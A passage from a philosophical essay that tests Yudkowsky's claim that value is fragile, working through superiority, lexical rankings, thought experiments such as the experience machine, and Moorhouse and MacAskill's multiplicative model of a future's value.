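Parfit's ranking doesn't determine how much value the Drab Eternity has. Somebody who shares it might refuse to exchange the eternity for a 50% chance of the century and a 50% chance of immediate death, in which case the eternity is worth more than half as much as the century to them. Somebody else who shares it might accept a 5% chance of the century and a 95% chance of immediate death, in which case the eternity is worth at most a twentieth as much to them.

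If the values of separate goods added up, enough of any lesser good would outweigh any finite good, so one good could be better than any amount of another only if it were infinitely more valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a finite difference can be enough if each extra good of the same kind adds less than the one before. In their example, three objects are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further object of the same kind adds half as much as the previous one. Any number of the least valuable objects is then worth less than 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so one object worth 5 is better than any number of them.

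Suppose a world contains one object worth 5 and enough of the least valuable objects to be worth almost 4 together. If values add across different kinds, this world is worth almost 9. Losing the higher good leaves almost 4, or about 44% of the total. No additional amount of the lower goods can make up for the loss, but the existing ones keep all their value. For a near-total collapse, the higher good would have to be worth at least nineteen times as much as all the lower goods together, and the ranking alone doesn't imply that it is.

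The diminishing additions also make goods of the same kind substitutes for one another, whereas Yudkowsky's fragility thesis requires different ingredients to be complements.

A defender can supply the scale by ranking the higher good so far above the lower ones that any finite amount of them is negligible beside it. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. (Knutsson uses "value lexicality" for superiority in general, but expects that Rabinowicz would reserve it for the narrower idea.) Losing the higher good then leaves only a negligible share of the value. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of the higher good would also be better than a guarantee of any amount of the lower ones. This breaks the continuity condition, so the gamble scale no longer applies.

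Even a lexical ranking makes only one ingredient critical, unless the goods are also complements. If friendship outranks variety, losing variety leaves friendship and almost all the value. If both share the highest rank and their values add, losing either one still leaves the value of the other.

Weak superiority is easier to believe than strong superiority, since it doesn't imply that one brief friendship is better than all the music ever written. But Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that the two are equivalent if we can rank all wholes consistently and weak independence holds. Weak independence is the harmless-sounding assumption that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

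The proof works by repeated replacement. Suppose that enough friendships, say a thousand, are better than any number of concerts, but that one friendship is not better than fifty concerts. If we replace the friendships one at a time with fifty concerts each, weak independence implies that no replacement makes the whole worse. Fifty thousand concerts are therefore at least as good as a thousand friendships, which contradicts the first assumption.

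People who believe in organic unities can reject weak independence, and often have reason to. Looking at a painting may be slightly better than listening to a piece of music, but for someone who has already looked at an identical painting, the music may be the better addition. So they can accept weak superiority, but they have to defend it by judging particular combinations, which the ranking seemed to make unnecessary.

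Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also find a difficulty about small steps, similar to the one about sharp minimums. Suppose a long series of relationships runs from deep friendship down to nodding acquaintance, each only slightly worse than the one before. They prove that if deep friendship is even weakly superior to nodding acquaintance, then some relationship in the series is weakly superior to the next one down. Enough of the slightly better kind would then be better than any amount of the slightly worse kind.

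They see two ways to respond. We might deny that deep friendship is superior, or accept that superiority need not involve a radical difference in value. On either response, superiority does not support the fragility thesis. One thing can even be weakly superior to another that is better than it. Suppose that each friendship adds 1 unit of value, without limit, while the first festival adds 3 and each later one adds half as much as the one before. One festival is then better than one friendship, but six friendships are better than any number of festivals, because the festivals' total value always stays below 6.

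### When the rest turns bad

If losing an ingredient turns other goods into evils, as when intelligence and courage without kindness produce cruelty, value can collapse even if only a few goods depend on that ingredient. Suppose again that ten goods, including kindness, contribute 10 each. If three of the others become worthless without kindness, 60% of the value remains. If those three become bad instead, at −20 each, they exactly cancel the remaining six and the future is worth nothing.

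Having more of the other ingredients also becomes dangerous. Extra intelligence is useless when a condition fails, but it makes the world worse when intelligence has turned bad. Such a future could be worse than extinction, and its retained share of value would be negative.

It is hard to show that the goods themselves have turned bad. A clever and fearless tyrant causes great suffering, but the suffering is an additional evil, and the tyrant's intelligence might be as good as ever. Malicious pleasure is a better example, but it is much less clear that knowledge or music could turn bad. Knutsson also discusses views on which bads have lexical priority over goods. On such a view, losing kindness could ruin a future by allowing one sufficiently terrible evil, however many goods remained and however good they were.

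The table sets out the pattern of losses that each premise predicts.

| Premise | Moderate shortage of the ingredient | Complete loss | More of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp minimum | No loss above the line, total loss below it | Nothing left | Doesn't help |
| Steep curve | Small loss at first, then a rapid fall | Nothing left | Doesn't help |
| Condition of one other good | No effect on that good while the condition holds | Only the ingredient and that good lose their value | Can make up for the loss |
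| Condition of all other goods | No effect on the others while the condition holds | Nothing left | Doesn't help |
| Enjoyment and worthy object both necessary | Goods that nobody enjoys, and enjoyment of worthless things, count for nothing | No well-being left, whichever is missing | Doesn't help |
| Higher good outranks lower goods | Depends on how much of the higher good remains | Lower goods keep their value, which may be a large or small share | Helps, but never makes up for losing enough of the higher good |
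| Absence turns other goods bad | Depends on when they turn bad | Little left, nothing left, or worse than nothing | Makes things worse if it means more of what has turned bad |

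## Do the thought experiments show a collapse?

Thresholds, conditions and ranked goods could each make an ingredient critical, but someone still has to show that the value of a future works in one of these ways. As evidence, Yudkowsky imagines three futures that each lack one thing, and he expects readers to see that nothing of worth is left.

A reader might judge such a future worse than the full one, much worse, or almost worthless. Only the last judgement implies a near-total collapse. The judgement also has to be about the loss of one ingredient alone, but each of Yudkowsky's stories removes more than the one he names.

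### One perfect moment, repeated

In the first future, a mind that cannot get bored replays one highly optimised experience for ever. If the experience lasts only a few seconds, this future lacks learning and lives that develop, as well as variety. Yudkowsky mentions only one mind, so presumably there is no friendship. Near the end of the essay, in the Read the Sequences reprint, he includes free choice among the things he wants from a civilisation, and the repeated moment doesn't allow that either.

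He doesn't say how long the experience lasts, which matters a lot. Suppose it is a complete human life of eighty years, full of friendship, discovery and surprise, and everyone in the galaxy lives exactly this life. Each life then contains plenty of variety, and only the variety between lives is missing. Many people would still prefer a galaxy of different lives, but it is hard to think this one is nearly worthless when everyone in it has a life that anybody would be glad to have. Much of what seems terrible about the original story may therefore be the loss of company and growth.

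If the values of good moments add up, even the short version is excellent, because every moment is as good as a moment can be. To conclude that it is worthless, we have to assume that a moment's value depends on whether it resembles other moments. Roderick Chisholm found a principle of this kind in the work of the philosopher Franz Brentano: other things being equal, it is better to combine two different goods than two similar ones. Heathwood cites Chisholm and Noah Lemos for the corresponding claim about varied lives. Neither claim determines how much value the repetitive whole has.

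We can work out how strong the principle would have to be. Suppose the full future contains a trillion different moments, each worth 1, and the repetitive future contains one of those moments played a trillion times. The first playing is worth 1, and the table shows how the value of the repetitive future depends on what the later playings are worth.

| Value of each repeat | Retained share |
|---|---|
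| The same as the first playing | 100% |
| Half as much | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 10% |
| A half for the second playing, a third for the third, and so on | less than a billionth |
| Nothing | a trillionth |

If repeats always keep some fixed share of their value, the future as a whole keeps about the same share. If their value falls towards zero, a long enough future loses almost all of its value. A defender of fragility therefore has to claim that a repeat is worth at most about a twentieth of a new moment, and someone can think variety is important without accepting that claim.

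The required discount is even larger if the repeated moment is better than the moments it replaces, as we would expect of a highly optimised experience. Suppose it is worth ten ordinary moments when it first occurs. If each repeat keeps a tenth of that value, the repetitive future is as good as the varied one. For the repetitive future to have only 5% of the varied one's value, each repeat would have to be worth at most 1/200 of the first occurrence.

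### Do duplicates count?

Some people think that an exact duplicate of a good experience adds nothing. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses the related question of whether two brains that go through exactly the same conscious states produce two experiences or only one. He argues that there are two. Otherwise, if the universe is so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere, we could not change the amount of pain in it, because any pain we prevented would still exist elsewhere.

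Bostrom's argument is about how many experiences there are, so somebody could accept it and still say that a duplicate has no value. But on that view, if a perfect copy of your life exists in a distant galaxy, your own life adds nothing to the value of the universe, and saving you from drowning would matter only because it affected other people or made your life differ from the copy's. A less extreme view is that duplicates count for less than originals. This avoids the conclusion that your life adds nothing, but it also implies that the repetitive future keeps some of its value.

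If the repeated experience were agony, hardly anybody would say that the trillionth repetition was harmless because it had happened before. A defender of fragility can reply that monotony makes good things less good without making bad things less bad. Moore's principle of organic unities allows this, since it doesn't require combinations of goods and combinations of evils to follow the same rule. But the defender then has to explain why the rules differ, and can't rely on a general claim that copies don't count.

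People may be divided about this because it is unclear what they are imagining. Participants in online discussions of Yudkowsky's work sometimes say they are torn between thinking that an extra copy of the same happy people adds nothing and thinking that it makes things twice as good. It probably matters whether we picture one person reliving the same hour or another person living it for the first time. In the second case, the person gains something they would not otherwise have had, even if somebody else already has it.

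### Boredom without anyone being bored

Heathwood cites Fred Feldman for the reply that variety may seem good in itself only because monotony causes boredom. Few people would pay much to see the same film a hundred times, because they would enjoy it less and less. In Yudkowsky's future the enjoyment never fades, so our experience with films is a poor guide to that future. People also sometimes regret becoming bored. A music lover may wish a favourite piece were still as moving as it was on first hearing, which suggests that losing interest isn't always a response to a real loss of value.

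Some readers who commented on Yudkowsky's posts didn't share his reaction. One wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and that if they want novelty, they want it for status. Another saw no reason why, once there was no more suffering to prevent, they shouldn't turn into "orgasmium", a hypothetical form of matter that does nothing but feel pleasure.

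Yudkowsky asked the first reader whether such people eat the same food every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. He thinks their lives look repetitive only from a distance. That seems right about most of them, but it shows only that real people have varied lives. The disagreement is about how much an unvaried life would be worth.

He also uses "boredom" in a fairly specific sense. He wants a steady supply of activities that teach us something, so changing the colours in a video game would not be enough. He doesn't object to endless breathing, or to endless thinking, which can always be about something new. Variety in this sense is close to learning. Variety alone is not enough for value, since random static never repeats itself and nobody would want a galaxy full of it.

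A reader who agrees with all this may still judge only that the repetitive future is worse, or much worse. To judge it almost worthless, the reader has to think that repeated joy is worth very little to the people who feel it, or that its worth to them hardly matters.

### Feelings with nothing behind them

The second future lacks contact with reality. It contains a mind that has most of the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. The mind feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when none of this has happened.

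This story too removes more than reality. The lover and the friend don't exist, so the mind is alone. Yudkowsky also calls this future "Boring and repetitive", because the mind only feels that its experiences are new. If so, the future has lost variety as well as reality, and we can't tell how much each loss damages it. Someone who already thinks that repetition ruins a future would find this one worthless even if illusions did no harm.

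A better test would keep companionship and variety. Imagine billions of people connected to a shared simulation. They meet each other, fall in love and compose music, and their days are as varied as ours. But the mountains they climb are not real, and the science they study describes only the program. They are wrong about a great deal, yet much of what they value is real, including their friendships. This future seems far from worthless. It also shows that contact with reality takes several forms, and losing contact with real mountains may matter much less than losing contact with real people.

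Yudkowsky's story is a version of the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In Nozick's example, scientists can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse. He thinks we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. He also thinks we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone in the tank has no definite character.

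Nozick was arguing against the idea that nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. One good reason to refuse the machine would refute that idea, and the reason only has to outweigh the extra pleasure the machine would give. He makes one much stronger remark, that plugging in is "a kind of suicide". If he meant that the person in the tank is no better off than a dead person, he would agree with Yudkowsky. But the remark comes after his point about character, and someone can accept that point and still think the person in the tank enjoys something worth having.

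### What people choose, and what their choices show

Hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, have tried to explain the refusals away. People may refuse because they worry that the machine will break down, or simply because they dislike giving up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in a 2010 study by reversing the choice. He asked American students to imagine a visitor telling them that, because of a mistake, they have been in an experience machine all along. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real lives.

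De Brigard varied what he told the students about those real lives. 46% chose to stay connected when he said nothing about them, 50% when the real life was that of a millionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when it was that of an inmate in a maximum-security prison. If people cared about reality above everything, far more should have left the machine. A preference for the familiar seems to explain at least some of the refusals in Nozick's version.

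The philosopher Dan Weijers found in a 2014 study that 84% of the students he asked rejected Nozick's original offer. He then wrote a version designed to remove any preference for the familiar. In it, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and respondents say which would be better for him from now on. Slightly more than half chose the machine.

People's answers also depend on which device is described. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that produces similar experiences. Roughly three in ten people accepted the machine, but about half accepted the pill. So some people who refuse the machine may be reacting to the tanks and electrodes rather than to the loss of reality.

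These experiments weaken Nozick's argument against hedonism, but even a unanimous refusal would not show a collapse. Someone who turns the machine down shows only that they think a real life is better, not how much better, and the fragility thesis is about the ratio between the two values. If a real life is worth 100, the person will refuse the machine whether life in it is worth 90 or 1.

We can learn a little more from the prison version. Those who preferred the machine to prison presumably thought the machine offered the better life. If they also thought life in prison would be worth a tenth as much as a good ordinary life, they were committed to valuing life in the machine at a tenth or more, which is at least twice the limit for a near-total collapse. This is only suggestive, because some of them may have thought prison would be worse than no life at all, and staying in the machine was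 also the familiar option.

In a footnote to his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more direct comparison, between the machine and nothing. He says he is no fan of experience machines but thinks a universe filled with bliss would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. So a person can dislike the machine and share Yudkowsky's view that reality matters, yet still deny that a future with everyone plugged in has lost nearly all its value.

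Carlsmith reports that several of his friends go further and endorse endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in experience machines, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. If they would still endorse these things after careful reflection, a future that Yudkowsky considers ruined would be very good by their standards. Yudkowsky might reply that reflection would change their minds, but Carlsmith calls the general assumption that people would converge in this way convenient and so far undefended.

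His point matters most to subjectivists, who use V to measure what some person or group cares about. For them, variety and reality could be critical ingredients of what Yudkowsky values but minor ingredients of what Carlsmith's friends value. Anyone who makes a claim about "human value" then has to say whose value it is. A realist can say that one side is wrong, but still needs a reason to think that it is the friends.

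### Discoveries with nobody there

In the third future, an unconscious machine goes on making real discoveries, and nobody exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible, because he finds consciousness confusing. Even if it isn't, the judgement that such a future would be "almost worthless" has much wider support.

Moore disagreed with Sidgwick's view that a world without consciousness would have no value, but his own view comes close to it. In *Principia Ethica* he compares a world of extraordinary beauty with a world that is one heap of filth, neither of which anybody will ever see. He thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist. But he later says that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being aware of beauty. If the awareness of beauty is typical of the great goods, Moore's view implies that value collapses almost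 completely without consciousness, even though he gives the unseen beautiful world some value.

The best-known cases against a collapse come from environmental philosophy. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can before he dies. Many people think this would be wrong, even in versions where only plants are left. If they are right, and it is wrong because of what the man destroys, then a forest has value without anyone to experience it. But the forest could still be worth less than a twentieth as much as a flourishing civilisation. Blocking the collapse requires giving the unconscious world a substantial share of that civilisation's value, and few people seem willing to do that.

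Carlsmith knows some people who see a weaker link between consciousness and moral importance. They lean towards illusionism, the theory that conscious experience, as philosophers usually describe it, is an illusion. On that theory, the difference between us and Yudkowsky's machine may be smaller than it appears, so it would be odd if all value depended on that difference. Carlsmith describes this as a fringe view.

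One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a silent world of ruins, overgrown by trees, would be beautiful even with nobody left to see it. But the reader added that its beauty really lies in our being able to perceive it now, through art and imagination. When we imagine a world without observers, we often picture it as it would look to someone standing there, and it is easy to attribute to that world an experience that only we are having.

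Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a universe of paperclips dull when the machine that made it would have mastered fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. If "dull" means that the universe's history would make a boring story, the reader may well be right to object. But in a universe without consciousness nobody hears the story, so whether it would be interesting doesn't settle whether the universe is worth anything.

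### One loss that removes many things

Consciousness is therefore the best candidate for a critical ingredient, but we can't remove it and keep everything else in place. Pleasure, felt affection and the enjoyment of music all consist partly of consciousness, so they would be lost too. Friendship and music, by contrast, can exist without each other.

So we learn little from the third future about how separate goods combine. Suppose a future contains pleasure worth 30, love worth 30, the enjoyment of beauty worth 25, conscious understanding worth 12, and records of discoveries worth 3 whether or not anyone reads them. The values add up to 100, and none of these goods makes any other more valuable. Losing consciousness still leaves only 3, because it removes four of the five goods. Someone who thinks all value is additive can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the third future.

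The proof that an additive future has at most one critical ingredient assumes that the ingredients are separate, as variety and contact with reality are. A defender could argue that for a hedonist, pleasure and consciousness are both critical, since nothing has value without pleasure and there is no pleasure without consciousness. But this counts one good twice, because consciousness is a necessary part of pleasure. We could lengthen the list in the same way by adding whatever else pleasure requires.

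If consciousness is the only critical ingredient, then the thesis that there are at least two is false. A defender of the thesis has to return to one of the other two futures to find a second critical ingredient, or find another candidate.

### Yudkowsky's shortlist

Yudkowsky suggested another candidate in a post about boredom from the same month as his essay on fragility. He calls it a fool's errand to list the most important human qualities, but then names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three whose loss would remove most of the expected value of the future. The three things missing from his imagined futures include contact with reality but not sympathy.

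The claim in this post is weaker than the one in the essay. "Most" of the value means more than half, so a future that kept 40% would fit the post's claim. "Expected" value also depends on probabilities, so losing sympathy could reduce it by making a catastrophic war more likely, even if a peaceful future without sympathy would be quite good. The essay's claim that the future itself becomes "null" is only about what that future is worth.

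It is hard to imagine a loss of sympathy without also imagining cruelty, which is bad in itself and not just the absence of something good. In a fairer test, people live far apart, each absorbed in music, mathematics or the exploration of an empty planet. They lead happy, varied lives and don't care about anyone else, but they never have the chance to hurt each other. Their lack of friendship and love is a severe loss. Yet a person who spends a happy life on mathematics seems to have something worth having, and it is hard to believe that a galaxy full of such people would be worth at most a twentieth as much as ours might be.

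Yudkowsky adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three qualities, so he doesn't think every ingredient is indispensable. In a comment on the fragility essay, he gives evolved aliens a low chance of having a sense of humour, a medium chance of having something like our boredom and a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain. If we could be friends with aliens who have no sense of humour, their civilisation presumably has considerable value, and humour is not a critical ingredient.

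Another commenter compared value to a tower. If four large beams hold it up, removing one is much worse than removing one of twenty-five small ones, but the commenter thought this shows how important each beam is more than how fragile the tower is. Similarly, if three qualities each account for about a third of the value, each is extremely important, but losing one would still leave about two thirds of the value.

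### Why a great loss can look like a total one

Yudkowsky presents his three futures after describing a galactic civilisation of strange beings with pleasures we can't imagine, and almost anything looks bleak by comparison. But the retained share depends on how the incomplete future compares with nothing as well as with the best future. Suppose the full future would contain as much value as a trillion good lives, and losing variety would destroy 60% of it. That would be a far greater disaster than any in history, but the remaining 40% would still be worth as much as 400 billion good lives, about fifty times the number of people alive today.

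So even if our horror at what a future has lost is justified, we can't conclude from it that the future has hardly any value left. The horror is a response to the size of the loss, and in a future this large, losing a tenth of the value would justify it just as much.

The word "dull" makes the same mistake easier to make. Yudkowsky first says that a future without human values will probably look dull and pointless, and later that losing a single dimension of value can make the future null. But whether something is dull depends on who is watching. A video of a stranger's wedding is dull to most people, yet the day may have been one of the best in the couple's lives. Similarly, an outside observer would soon tire of the repeated moment that the person living it enjoys every time. We need a further argument to conclude from the observer's boredom that the participant's enjoyment is worth nothing.

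Large numbers cause a different problem. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The number of birds made almost no difference to the average answers, which were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People apparently pictured one bird covered in oil and offered money to relieve the feeling it gave them.

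This insensitivity biases us especially against the repetitive future, because quantity is its main attraction. If a trillion joyful moments produce no stronger feeling in us than one does, we will conclude that the repeats add nothing, whether or not they do. The bias can also make value seem less fragile, because we may fail to grasp how much better a full galaxy would be than a single happy planet, and so give the planet too large a share of the value.

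A critic of Yudkowsky points out that people don't value a hundred viewings of a film a hundred times as much as one, or saving a hundred strangers a hundred times as much as saving one. Yudkowsky treats the first pattern as part of a precious human value and the second as an error to be corrected by multiplying. One plausible reason to treat them differently is that a viewer gets less out of a film they have already seen, while the hundredth stranger has as much to lose as the first. But by that reasoning, the same wonderful experience should count every time a different person has it.

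### Asking about gambles instead

The gamble scale is a better test than asking whether a future sounds dull, provided we describe the incomplete future in enough detail to make clear that only one ingredient is missing. The share of value retained is then the chance of the full future at which people are indifferent between the gamble and the incomplete future.

Leaving out anyone who already exists also helps, because people may refuse to risk extinction simply to avoid killing those alive today. Suppose a distant galaxy is empty and nobody from Earth will ever visit it. You can press one of two buttons. The first fills the galaxy with people who all live the same excellent eighty-year life. The second gives a 6% chance of filling it with just as many people, whose lives are equally good but all different, and a 94% chance that it stays empty forever.

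Anyone who thinks that variety between lives is a critical ingredient has to press the second button. Most people might well press the first, including many who find the identical lives disturbing. We can ask the same question about the shared simulation and the happy solitary mathematicians. If the first button instead produces a galaxy of unconscious machines making discoveries, the second is much more attractive, since a 94% chance of an empty galaxy hardly seems worse than the certainty of a galaxy with no conscious beings.

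Dislike of risk can still raise the answers by a few percentage points, as the Japanese health study suggests. An answer slightly above 5% is therefore only weak evidence against the thesis, but an answer of 40% is strong evidence against it.

Changing the size of the galaxy would also be useful. If someone is indifferent at 40% for a thousand people and at 1% for a trillion, they may think that repeats of the same life soon stop adding value, as in the lower rows of the table. That would support fragility in very large futures. But they should then also accept that, once there are enough identical happy people, creating a billion more does almost no good.

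## Does treating value as a product show that most futures lose most value?

The gamble test measures how much value one loss would remove. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same scale to ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives. They call a future mostly-great if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has at least 90%. They conclude that even mostly-great futures are a narrow target, which we would be very unlikely to hit unless people worked out what is best and deliberately aimed at it.

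Yudkowsky compares a good future with the same future minus one ingredient, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the futures we are likely to get with the best one. A likely future could fall far short of the best because it lacks one essential ingredient, because it is mediocre in several ways, or because it is too small. So Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion could be true even if no ingredient is essential.

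MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, compares the value of ensuring survival with the value of improving the future. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future, if we survive, would be worth 10% as much as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that we get the best future if we survive would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%.

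### A catalogue of flaws

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Many of us would call this at least mostly-great, but it could have serious flaws that the people living in it don't notice.

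A future might have the wrong number of people. If the value of a population is its total wellbeing, a small population of superb lives could have only a tiny fraction of the value of a much larger one. If only wellbeing above some critical level counts in a population's favour, a vast population of short, mildly happy lives could be worse than no population at all.

Digital minds might come to outnumber humans. If people own them like software, these minds could be much worse off than they might have been. If they all get the vote, they could soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

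People could also be wrong about wellbeing. A future full of blissful machines without autonomy would lose almost all value if knowledge and friendship matter. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported the blissful machines. The list also includes banning the most valuable goods, filling the universe with identical lives, letting the first settlers claim most of space, and locking in values that nobody has thought through.

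Moorhouse and MacAskill think history shows how easy such mistakes are. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today, factory farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists would each name a different catastrophe, but all could say that the modern world has lost a significant fraction of its potential. This is still a much weaker claim than saying it has lost 95%.

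The catalogue doesn't describe any single set of values. Blissful machines and ambitious friends are failures on opposite theories of wellbeing, so no theory counts both against the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that often no option would be great on most reasonable views. This is a good reason to worry about moral error, but it doesn't follow that a dozen items on the list are a dozen factors in one measure of value. A hedonist who adds up happiness, for instance, sees no value in autonomy or diversity for their own sake.

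### Five factors between 0 and 1

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be the product of relatively independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise great future. A future of happy, free clones would lack diversity, and a future of happy, varied, engineered drones would presumably lack autonomy. In their view, both could fall far short of the ideal.

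They add a toy model, in which

V = x(1) × x(2) × … × x(N),

and each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. One low factor can bring V close to zero. In their example, the numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the other five would multiply to about 0.71.

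Because the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, or 0.5^N. This shrinks quickly as N grows, although the average factor stays at 0.5. For five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill report a mean of about 0.03, a 75th percentile of 0.034 and a best feasible future of about 0.48. The standard formulas for this model confirm all three figures. They also give a median of about 0.009, so half of all futures have less than 2% of the value of the best feasible one.

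Here the best feasible future is the one at the 99.9th percentile, although the essay's definition puts it at the 99.99th. Using the 99.99th percentile would raise its value to 0.64, which would make the typical future look slightly worse by comparison.

The table keeps the 99.9th percentile and shows how the results change under other assumptions. The numbers are new calculations, except for the figures in the first row that Moorhouse and MacAskill report.

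| How five factors determine value | Mean | Best feasible | Mean as a share of best feasible | Futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, each factor from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Average, each factor from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 57.5% | 69% |
| Product, all five factors always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 16.8% | 13% |
| Product, each factor from 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 67.5% | 98% |
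| Geometric mean, each factor from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 46.6% | 41% |

In the same set of futures, most are mostly-great if value is the average of the factors, but hardly any are if value is their product.

In the product model, most nearly worthless futures are mediocre in several ways at once, rather than missing one ingredient as Yudkowsky describes. About 68% of futures have less than 5% of the best feasible value, but only 23% have any factor below 0.05. So at least two thirds of the nearly worthless futures have no factor that low. A future that scores 0.45 on all five factors, for example, has only about 4% of the best feasible value.

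### Which assumptions matter?

Multiplying the factors makes value collapse only if factors can fall close to zero. If each of the five runs from 0.8 to 1, the mean product is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and the worst future is worth 0.33. Whether factors fall that low is partly an empirical question. For example, diversity might be near zero only if almost everyone were identical, and someone could accept the product and still think such a future very unlikely. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the range from 0 to 1 as an illustration and give no evidence that real futures are spread evenly across it.

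Whether the factors are independent also matters, though less. They could be correlated, since a wise and wealthy society might do well on all of them and a tyranny badly on all of them. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the mean is more than five times as high as with independent factors, because a high score on one factor is never multiplied by a low score on another. Even then, only 13% of futures are mostly-great.

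The product also makes value grow very steeply. Doubling all five factors multiplies the product by 32 but only doubles the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product. Both measures rank all futures in the same order, and both are zero if any factor is zero. Yet the average future has 46.6% of the best feasible value under the geometric mean and 6.5% under the product.

As with taking logarithms, only preferences between gambles can decide which scale is right. Suppose a future has half as much as it could have had of five good things, including happiness, autonomy and diversity. If value is the product of the five, this future is worth 1/32 of the full future, so a 4% chance of the full future and a 96% chance of extinction would be better than getting this one for certain. If value is their geometric mean, the chance of the full future would have to be more than 50%. Most people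 would probably find the second answer easier to believe, and it makes a mediocre future much less of a disaster.

### Is there an argument for multiplying?

Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce the product as "one model" of how a single flaw can do so much damage. In their conclusion, they say it is plausible that the value of the future is "well-described as a product of many independent factors". They give several illustrations in between, but they don't derive the product from simpler assumptions, the way Keeney derives his formula.

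The first illustration is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On this view, even an enormous future could be worth almost nothing if the wrong kind of being filled it. The total is a product, since it equals the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. But it is also a sum over separate lives, and nobody's life counts for more because other people's lives go well. As with years of life and quality of life, one factor is the amount of something and the other is how good each unit is. It doesn't follow that happiness, autonomy and diversity also multiply.

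The clones and the drones are more relevant examples, because diversity and autonomy are separate ingredients. But these futures could "fall far short of ideal" under other ways of combining the ingredients too. If value were the average of happiness, autonomy and diversity, a future of clones with no diversity would lose a third of its value, which is also far short of ideal. If value were the product of the three, that future would lose all of its value. The example supports multiplying only if readers share that much stronger judgement.

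Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare value with wealth, which roughly follows the distribution we would expect if many factors multiplied to produce it. People who score well on every factor can be hundreds of times richer than those who score well on most of them. But these factors are causes of wealth. Even if talent is useless for making money without health or luck, it doesn't follow that friendship is worthless without variety. Moore separated causal dependence from dependence in value when he denied that the parts of an organic unity have to keep one another in existence.

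Their last comparison is with people whose lives go well except for chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. They suggest that such a person's wellbeing might be closer to that of a median life than to the best lives. That seems plausible, but a median life is usually well worth living. In the health ratings that Noto and colleagues collected, no single severe problem came close to causing a collapse either.

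The examples make it believable that some good things multiply together to some extent, but they don't establish that five or more factors do, or that each can reduce a future's value to zero.

### Size and efficiency

The second half of the essay doesn't rely on the product. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (less than 1%, say) when nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, including some on which goods don't enhance one another.

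On a linear view, twice the resources can support twice the value, and each region of space contributes independently of the others. We could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled only the Milky Way and the rest went to waste, it would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Because value is added across galaxies, losing the others would not reduce the Milky Way's own value, which is just a tiny share of the possible total.

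A civilisation that spread across the universe could still miss out on most of the value it could achieve, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Suppose the best use yields a hundred times as much value per unit of matter and energy as ordinary good uses. A civilisation that devotes a tenth of its resources to the best use and the rest to ordinary ones would achieve only about 11% of the value it could.

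Moorhouse and MacAskill think such inequality is likely. They note that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is suggestive at best, since intensity isn't the same as value, and people's memories of two experiences are weak evidence about what a civilisation could do with a star. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the value of an arrangement of resources will have a fat-tailed distribution if it depends on a product of many dimensions. That may be true, but the argument already assumes a product, so it isn't independent support.

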